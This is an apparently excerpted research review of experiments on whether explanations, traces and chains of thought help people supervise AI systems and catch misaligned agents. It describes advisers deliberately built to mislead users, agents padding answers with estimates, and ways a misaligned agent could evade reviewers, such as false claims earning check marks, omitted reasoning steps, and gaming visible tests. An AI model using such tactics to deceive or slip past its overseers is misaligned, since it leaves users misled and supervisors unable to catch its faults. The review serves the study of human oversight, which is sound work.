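A language model can write a convincing case for almost any recommendation. In an experiment by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and colleagues, 228 people screened 48 proposals for a competition on fairer access to health care. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says that 72 of the screeners were experts. One group worked without AI advice, another received recommendations from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model released in 2023), and a third received the same recommendations with written reasons.

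Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that AI recommendations improved screeners' decisions when given alone, but not when given with reasons. Screeners who read the reasons followed the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through. Lane and colleagues write that the reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a bad recommendation. They think people accepted the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

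"Correct" here means agreeing with the expert panel, though a proposal the panel dislikes can still deserve a place. The comparison between the two AI groups is still fair because screeners in both received the same recommendations. It gives some direct evidence that providing reasons for AI recommendations can make human checks less effective.

More persuasive explanations don't seem to improve people's decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested narratives of varying persuasiveness in a large experiment. The narratives made people rely on the AI somewhat more, but at every level of persuasiveness, people were about as accurate as when they saw only the AI's predictions. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives might make decisions worse.

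Explanations can also target the individual reader. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) inferred what each of 167 participants cared about in a decision and adjusted the explanations to match. In two of the three tasks, participants agreed with the advice more often when the match was closer. In the third, which had higher stakes, matching mainly improved how people felt about the explanations. This gives some support to Yun and colleagues' warning that a system could use what it knows about people's values to steer them.

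In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) built AI advisers to serve someone other than the user. They imagined a shop owner who pays to have a navigation system send drivers past his shop. Fifty participants chose a route on a map that showed how long each route took. An AI adviser then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and participants chose again.

| Adviser | How it argued for the route | How often people switched |
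|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, true but unhelpful remarks about traffic and terrain | Over 43% |
| Contrastive | Compared the route only with worse ones | Over 43% |
| Sociable | Flattered the driver's taste | 18% |
| Statistical | Gave general formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Plain | Listed the routes by speed and gave no reasons | 10.7% |

Eighty-eight percent of participants changed their minds at least once. The same percentage chose to have one of the advisers installed in their car, and most of those who chose one picked one of the two that had misled people most often. Participants could see the travel times throughout, so the explanations drew them away from evidence they already had.

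The exhaustive adviser told no lies, so requiring every statement in an explanation to be true would not have stopped it. Masters and colleagues recommend giving people relevant information in a standard form and letting them make their own comparisons. Their results support this, although the plain adviser differed from the others in several ways and still misled people about one time in ten. The sample was small, and choosing a slow route in the experiment had no real consequences. This study comes closer to misalignment than most because the adviser's goal conflicted with the user's. But Masters and colleagues wrote the arguments themselves, so the study shows how such explanations can affect people, not how often a trained system would produce them.

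### Getting people to read and think first

An explanation cannot help someone who doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants answered once, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In one case, the explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw this case and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

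Across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. They were not simply careless, since the share of right answers rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, and those who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer. When the AI agreed with their first answer, as it did in the case with the hidden instruction, people read more briefly and almost never changed their minds.

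That is a sensible way to save time when the advice is honest, but it means that outputs that look right get the least attention, such as the lookup-table "compiler" that scored high on the visible tests.

People may read explanations more carefully when the explanations are easy to check or mistakes matter more. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when good performance earned a reward. This may explain part of the disagreement between experiments, since many experiments use low stakes and explanations that take as much work to check as doing the task itself.

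Another approach forces people to think before they accept advice, for example by withholding the system's suggestion until they have answered. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reviews experiments with such prompts. The prompts reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing the advice and explanation straight away, but some took more time. People also liked the prompts less, so choosing a design by user satisfaction would probably mean rejecting the more effective one.

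According to Harvard's engineering school, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in earlier work that people accept wrong AI suggestions even when they could have reached the right decision alone. They also found that people differ in how much they enjoy analytical thinking, so an explanation that helps one supervisor may go unread by another.

A system can also present the case against its own answer. In one fact-checking experiment, people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave evidence both for and against a claim. A model with its own goal could choose weak evidence against its answer, so a separate model or a person might have to provide that evidence.

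False alarms may rise as overreliance falls, so lower overreliance alone does not show that any of these methods improves supervision. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation agreed with it less often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the rejected advice was wrong.

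## Experiments in guessing an agent's goal from explanations

Goal-identification experiments test whether people can name an agent's goal, which they don't need to know to catch a wrong piece of advice. In the main experiment, participants saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and chose its goal from four options. They were right between 22.5% and 53.0% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

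### How a reward function sets a goal

Most of the agents in these experiments come from reinforcement learning. After each action, a formula called the reward function produces a number, and training makes actions that lead to higher totals more likely. If an agent receives the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on until step T, training raises the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. An agent that receives half a point for every step it stays alive learns to avoid danger. If the developers put a minus sign in front of the half point, the same training produces an agent that gets itself killed as fast as possible. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that reward functions are hard to design, and that checking whether one is correct is just as hard.

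*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes how to test whether people can guess an agent's goal from explanations. Researchers train several agents in the same world with different reward functions, explain one agent's behaviour, and ask people to pick its goal from a list.

Predicting an agent's next action is an easier test than identifying its goal. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who predicts the next one correctly may still not know its purpose. When the test is to identify the goal, the explanation cannot state it, since that would give away the answer. This restriction matters little for alignment, because a reviewer could not rely on a misaligned system's statement of its own goal.

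### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the test with Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained one agent for each of four goals:

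| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

The agent trained to lose a life is the closest to a misaligned one, because no ordinary player would want it.

The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a picture of one moment in the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour. Participants guessed which of the four goals the agent had and rated their confidence.

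| Explanation | What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards | A text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The picture with the areas that most influenced the next move highlighted | 22.5% |

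The videos probably worked best because they showed a series of actions, and a goal is easier to recognise from a series than from a single move. Participants identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time. They did worse when two goals led to similar play, and mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly. They recognised the agent trained to lose a life in 45 of about 100 answers. In another 49, they thought it was trying to survive or to eat pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues note that their agents sometimes played badly, and in a short clip it may be hard to tell bad play from trying to lose a life.

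Predicted rewards helped participants identify only one of the four goals, losing a life, which they got right 50.5% of the time. The agent trained for that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so participants just had to notice the minus sign. For the other three goals, they were correct about 30% of the time. The predictions probably contained more information than participants used, since a steady half point per step would suggest survival and occasional whole points would suggest eating. But participants had to work this out from the reward functions, and they rated these explanations the hardest to understand.

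A description of the next action, such as a move to the left, fits almost any goal. Participants who saw these descriptions correctly identified the survival agent 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for about a third of the other agents. Much of their apparent success therefore came from favouring that answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible, which would be a serious problem for anyone looking for misaligned behaviour. With these descriptions, participants took longer to give right answers than wrong ones, perhaps because some of them worked out how the move would serve each goal.

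The most common answer was wrong for all four agents when participants saw saliency maps. Most participants who saw maps of the agent trained to lose a life thought it had some other goal, and the largest group chose eating dots. A highlighted ghost shows that the ghost influenced the move, but the agent could be fleeing it, hunting it or running into it. Towers and colleagues add that people can read a map correctly only if the features they think matter for a goal are the ones the network uses for it.

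No group in this experiment answered without explanations, so the results are compared with chance. Chance is a fair estimate of what people would score from the pictures alone, because each picture appeared with explanations of all four agents. This comparison does not show whether the videos were better than watching the agent play. The videos were recordings of behaviour, so people who watched an ordinary game for the same length of time might have done equally well.

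In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 participants studied an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight what influenced an action, some saw bars that divided the predicted reward by type, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. This suggests that knowing what influenced an action is more useful when people also know what rewards the agent expected from it.

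### Confident wrong answers

Participants in the Ms. Pacman experiment were often confident in wrong answers. With descriptions of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only 28% of those were right. With saliency maps, they were very confident in 45 answers, and 24.4% of those were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, where 31.2% of the "unconfident" answers and 60.3% of the "very confident" answers were right. Even then, a developer who relied only on the very confident answers would have been wrong about 40% of the time.

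Participants' ratings did not show which explanations were best either. They rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 with the videos and 3.50 with the next-action descriptions, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. Towers and colleagues report that participants in two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, also performed poorly but were highly confident. Septon's participants were asked to choose the better of two agents, and Huber's were asked to pick the rewards that mattered most to an agent.

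Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores. Towers and colleagues would also add attention checks if they repeated the study.

### Picking a language model's training objective

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The score does not show which qualities earn a high score, which might be accuracy, length or a willingness to help with crimes. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that describes these qualities in words. It compares a model's answers to the same prompts at successive stages of training, and a language model proposes objectives that would explain the changes. Obj-Disco keeps the objectives that best explain the scores, such as "increase response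 length and verbosity", and gives each a weight.

In a user study, 20 participants saw how a model's answers to four prompts had changed during training, and picked the objective behind the changes from four descriptions. When Obj-Disco chose the examples to illustrate the objective clearly and on varied topics, participants were right 39.9% of the time (±6.5 percentage points). With random examples they were right 25.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. This comparison shows that the choice of examples matters, which the Ms. Pacman experiment could not have shown.

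But the answer counted as correct was the objective that Obj-Disco itself had inferred and that the examples were meant to illustrate. A language model wrote the three wrong options after reading the same examples, so some of them may have described real changes. If so, 39.9% underestimates how well people understood what they saw. The result is also less certain than its margin of error suggests, because the statistical test treats the 400 answers from 20 participants as independent.

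Chen and colleagues also checked the objectives that Obj-Disco had found without asking people to guess, by training new models on them. These models earned over 90% of the reward that the original training had achieved. Despite this close match, the part that Obj-Disco missed could be the dangerous one. In one run on a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, the method gave "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice.

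Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs on that reward model. Asking a language model directly for a list of objectives never produced one. When Chen and colleagues replaced a harmful objective from one run with its opposite and trained the model again, none of ten further runs listed a misaligned objective, so the method does not report misalignment indiscriminately. A developer could probably spot a harmful objective in a short written list more easily than she could infer it from examples. But a language model identified the misaligned objectives in this test, so how often people would notice them is unknown.

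### Finding what made an agent fail

People did much better in an experiment where the explanation showed them what to compare. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee in a small simulated world, with invented recipes that might include lava. The researchers then changed the world so that the agents failed or worked inefficiently. Seventy participants watched videos of the results and tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 6.25% chance of being right.

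All participants saw the video and four stills from it. Those in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each still, showing how the surroundings should have looked for the agent to take the right action. Singh and colleagues produced these pictures with a "reverse world model". An ordinary world model predicts what will follow from a situation and an action, while the reverse model infers what came before a given situation.

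| What the researchers changed | Right answers without explanations | Right answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Moved an object it needed | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Removed an object it needed | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All four scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

Participants with explanations took no longer than the others. Like the Siemens workers, they could find the fault by comparing two pictures, which again fits Fok and Weld's view of verification.

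The agents still had the right goal, so participants were looking for an obstacle rather than a misaligned objective. In the scenario most like misalignment, removing an unnecessary object disrupted the agent because its behaviour depended on something that should have been irrelevant. That fault was the hardest to find, and nearly three-quarters of participants missed it even with the explanation. Participants knew that every agent had a problem, and one of the four pictures always showed the moment it went wrong. A supervisor would have to find that moment first, and the study could not measure how often the pictures would raise a false alarm about an agent that was working properly.

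### Predicting the next move from a written explanation

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations of agents in a simulated search and rescue mission. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

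Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple yes-or-no tests, to copy the agent's behaviour. They then gave a language model the tests that led to the agent's current move, and the model wrote an explanation. If the tests were only about unexplored rooms, even though rubble was visible, the agent was probably exploring. These explanations raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold compared with no explanation, and participants did about as well with them as with explanations by a human expert.

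For comparison, a language model also wrote explanations from samples of the agent's situations and actions, without the decision tree. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with these. Together, the two ratios imply that the explanations without the tree made people's predictions worse than no explanation did, although Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this.

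Another part of the study suggests why. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain an exploring agent's move at moments when both kinds of agent would make the same move. Without the tree, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy in none of 20 cases, because it assumed that the agent was trying to clear rubble and rescue people. With the tree, it was right in 90%. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But the error matters for alignment, because a system that explains an agent's behaviour by assuming the expected goal will describe a misaligned agent as aligned.

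Participants could not reliably identify false statements in the explanations, and on average they found explanations written without the tree as helpful as those written with it. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of a different agent.

### Explaining the reward function itself

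Developers could also show people the reward function, or the goal a system has inferred, instead of making them guess it from behaviour. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed an experiment to compare ways of doing this, which include describing the reward's features and their weights and demonstrating the behaviour the reward produces. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones. The success of the videos in Ms. Pacman fits that expectation, though one game is not enough to test it.

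They also proposed four tests of whether people have understood a reward function:

- Describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
- Pick the relevant features from a list and say how much each counts.
- Choose the best of several courses of action by the robot's standard.
- Demonstrate the best behaviour themselves, scored as R(their demonstration) / R(the best possible one), where R is the total reward.

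The tests measure different abilities. Someone might know that a delivery robot gets points for speed and loses them for collisions, but not foresee that it will cut across a playground.

A robot that learns its goal from people can also explain what it has not learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a user shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. She keeps the cup upright every time, but her distance from the laptop varies. Perhaps she doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps she was concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues express the problem in a formula for how likely she is to demonstrate a particular path:

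P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ).

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much that feature matters to her, and βᵢ is how carefully she attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ disappears from the formula, so the demonstrations don't show whether she cares about the feature. The robot therefore looks for features that varied a lot and tells her, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop. She then demonstrates the task again, keeping that distance in mind.

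In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a message than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The Ms. Pacman experiment did not compare explanations with watching in this way. However, the robot's messages can only cover features it already measures.

### When nobody supplies a list

Identifying a goal in these experiments is easier than real supervision in some ways. Towers and colleagues chose goals that should lead to visibly different play, whereas a misaligned agent may behave almost exactly as intended, as the lookup-table "compiler" did on its visible tests. Participants also chose from a list that included trying to lose a life, a goal few would have thought of by themselves. A supervisor without such a list could miss the true goal because they never considered it.

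In other ways the participants had a harder task than a developer would. They saw one picture and one explanation at a time, and half of them finished the whole survey in about 14 minutes. A developer can watch an agent for days, change the maze and run the agent again, so low scores in these experiments do not mean she would fail.

None of the agents had learned to hide anything. Towers and colleagues took their videos from the agent's training, and those videos would be misleading if an agent played well only when its developers were watching.

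The failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. If people cannot use a saliency map to tell which of four simple goals an agent has, the same kind of map is unlikely to reveal an unlisted goal in a more complicated system. The 53% achieved with videos is much weaker evidence that people could identify the goals of agents that conceal them. A harder test would remove the list of goals, as in Sanneman and Shah's free-response question or audits where AI investigators search for a hidden behaviour.

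## Experiments in checking an agent's reasoning and action records

Someone who supervises an AI agent gets a trace of what it did and has to notice any faults herself, without a list of possible goals to choose from. Researchers have tested how well people do this with agents that browse the web, write code and edit spreadsheets. Nearly all the faults in these experiments were errors, such as a guessed price or a forgotten refund, made by agents working on the task the user had set. They are therefore again only a weak stand-in for misaligned behaviour.

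### Errors that people missed in a web agent's trace

Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research, operates a web browser, runs code and handles files for its user. Its trace lists the plan, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people could check the agent's work. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

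In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent. One of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual Seattle Aquarium passes were wrong.

In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the child price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also tended to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

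The trace itself could be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted the result anyway.

There is no evidence that these mistakes were deliberate, but an agent rewarded in training for answers that look complete might also fill in a missing price with an estimate. Someone who finds the estimate can correct the answer, but she cannot tell from one trace whether the agent made a one-time mistake or does this whenever it lacks a number.

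### Summaries of the process and checklists for the answer

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. In the second study, the researchers therefore tried three shorter displays, which they prepared by hand and showed beside the full trace:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests to the museum.

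Each participant judged nine finished answers, three with each display. Two of every three were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it may correctly show that the agent opened the right website and looked up a price, even if the agent read the wrong line. People would be similarly inclined to accept a misaligned agent's answer if its steps looked ordinary. The specification instead has the reader check whether the answer meets each need, which is closer to the verification that Fok and Weld recommend.

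The comparison is only suggestive, however. Each display came with its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may be due to errors that were easier to spot. The researchers also decided afterwards to count "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks. Even with the best display, participants missed about a third of the wrong answers.

Participants liked the specification best on average, narrowly ahead of the text with links. Some found it confusing because it separated the answer from how the agent reached it, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

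### Faster error finding and more confidence in wrong answers

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

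The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M_new − M_standard) / s.

M is the average with each interface, s is the standard deviation of the individual results, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants caught an error, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the standard trace. With s at about 61.7 seconds and J at 0.97, g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The overall results in the table use a version of the formula designed for comparing the same people under two conditions.

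| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

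The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected no right answers, whereas they rejected two with the standard trace.

These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, so the new interface may not help people find errors faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Catching 13 of 24 errors is compatible with a true detection rate between about 35% and 72%, and the uncertainty is even greater because each person contributed several judgements. The results are therefore compatible with the interface improving detection considerably or making it worse.

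If the rise in confidence is real, it is a serious drawback, because a reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer will pass it on instead of asking a colleague. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements caused the rise. They deliberately based the display on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it had not. A misaligned agent could get the same marks by making false claims, unless a separate checker compared each claim with the website.

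Participants were free to use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. One also said that he or she could check particular facts, but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. A trace records only what the agent did, so people checking it may miss errors caused by steps the agent left out.

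### Code that passed its tests

A programmer can test an agent's code directly, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

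The researchers' study measures how vigilant people are without special help. Because it did not vary what the agent explained, the study cannot show whether an explanation would make people more vigilant.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed or failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high for unresolved defects as for resolved ones. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for the others. Experienced programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

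One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
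| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, where people repeated an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. A more complete trace would not have helped in those cases, but an explanation of what the result meant might have.

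Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The gap remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across the whole study, people who had already met a visible defect resolved about the same share of silent ones (40%) as people who had not (39%).

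If the pattern holds, it is a problem for supervising agents that rarely misbehave, since a reviewer will usually have just seen a correct result. Participants did improve, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had actually performed. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but employers could provide similar feedback.

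Like the lookup-table "compiler", a silent defect passes the tests the user can see. But the researchers had put these defects into short functions that a participant could read in minutes, and the agent had no goal that an honest answer about its code would have hindered. Asking a misaligned agent to check its own work could be worse than not asking, because a reassuring reply might lead the user to stop looking for problems.

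### Mistakes in a written chain of thought

A trace may also include the agent's chain of thought. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in such text. Each of 800 people recruited online saw one case, which included a picture and a description of someone's conduct, a model's reasoning about whether the conduct was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

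| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% (false alarms) | |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Readers were half as sensitive to omissions as to contradictions, as measured by d′, which is calculated from the rates in the table. To notice an omission, a reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

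The weakness in detecting omissions matters most for misalignment, because a model can conceal a plan without writing anything false. An agent that wrote about parsing theory while filling a table with stored answers would have omitted the one fact its user needed, that the answers were stored. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models.

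People who missed an error agreed with the verdict nearly as much as people who read intact reasoning. Their average agreement was 4.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for those who read intact reasoning and 3.30 for those who spotted an error.

Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident (40.5% of cases) than when it sounded hesitant (50.4%). These averages are too low to come from flawed reasoning alone, so they probably include the intact cases, and part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. Still, a model can easily sound confident whether or not its reasoning is sound.

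Everyone in this experiment read a chain of thought, so the experiment cannot show whether people judge verdicts better with one than without. Participants were also told to look for an error, which supervisors seldom are. The flaws were edits to reasoning about a moral question and did not serve a hidden aim. The experiment also does not address whether a model's own chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer.

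Park and colleagues tested whether another model could check the text instead, using different instructions. The model caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors. With a list of error types to look for, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged 20% of the intact chains. When told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the intact chains. It was worse at telling the two kinds of chain apart with this last instruction than with the list (d′ of 1.28 compared with 1.65), and caught more omissions only because it flagged chains more readily.

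### Tools that mark or rearrange the reasoning

Automatic checking can at least show a human reader where to look. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a chain of thought into sentences and identifies which statements depend on which. ReasonDiag checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A diagram shows how a suspected error affects later steps.

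In a test on 13 chains of thought, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, given a simple instruction, found fewer of the faulty sentences (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%). Chen and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms because readers can dismiss a wrong flag more easily than they can find an unmarked error in a long text. The logic program flags even small leaps and unstated assumptions, so it might catch some of the omissions that Park's readers missed, though it would also produce many unnecessary warnings.

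Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two chains of thought. In one, the model first said it was unsure about a baseball statistic and later treated the same statistic as settled. One participant noticed the change by following the links between steps. Participants liked the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. However, the study had no comparison group and did not measure a detection rate, so it is unknown whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text.

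A larger experiment suggests that favourable ratings are a poor guide here. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Schröppel had a model write its reasoning as separate steps, each containing everything a reader needs to check it. Readers could click a step to see what it depended on, and could correct it. Eighty participants checked four maths solutions, two of them wrong, presented either in this format or as ordinary reasoning.

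| Measure | Rewritten reasoning | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Right judgements | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right, among people who had recognised a mistake | 36% | 60% |

The ratings were significantly higher for the rewritten reasoning. Both differences in performance favoured the ordinary reasoning, but neither was significant. Only 13 of 37 people with the rewritten reasoning recognised at least one of the two mistakes, compared with 24 of 43 with the ordinary reasoning (last row). That difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that the rewritten format helps people find errors.

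Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the rewritten reasoning was about three times as long. By Fok and Weld's account, self-contained steps should help because each one is easier to check. But a reader still has to check every step, and a misaligned model could put a false claim in any of them.

### Taking part while the agent works

In most of these studies, people review work that is already finished. In practice, reviewers may have little information about what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the agent's closing report in real coding sessions mentions only about one in eleven of its actions. Alternatively, users can follow and correct the work as it happens.

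Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built Pista, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. Before starting, Pista lists its planned actions and the decisions the user may want to make, such as what to do about missing values. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, it shows the formula, the cells involved and a reason. The user can ask questions, change only that step, or try an alternative and compare the results.

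Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one financial task and an ordinary version of the same agent for another. The ordinary version made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Measure | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Parts of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

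Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Participants understood the agent's work better with Pista, but it is unclear whether they found more issues, because the counts include issues the tool pointed out and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for them. The final spreadsheets were not noticeably better either.

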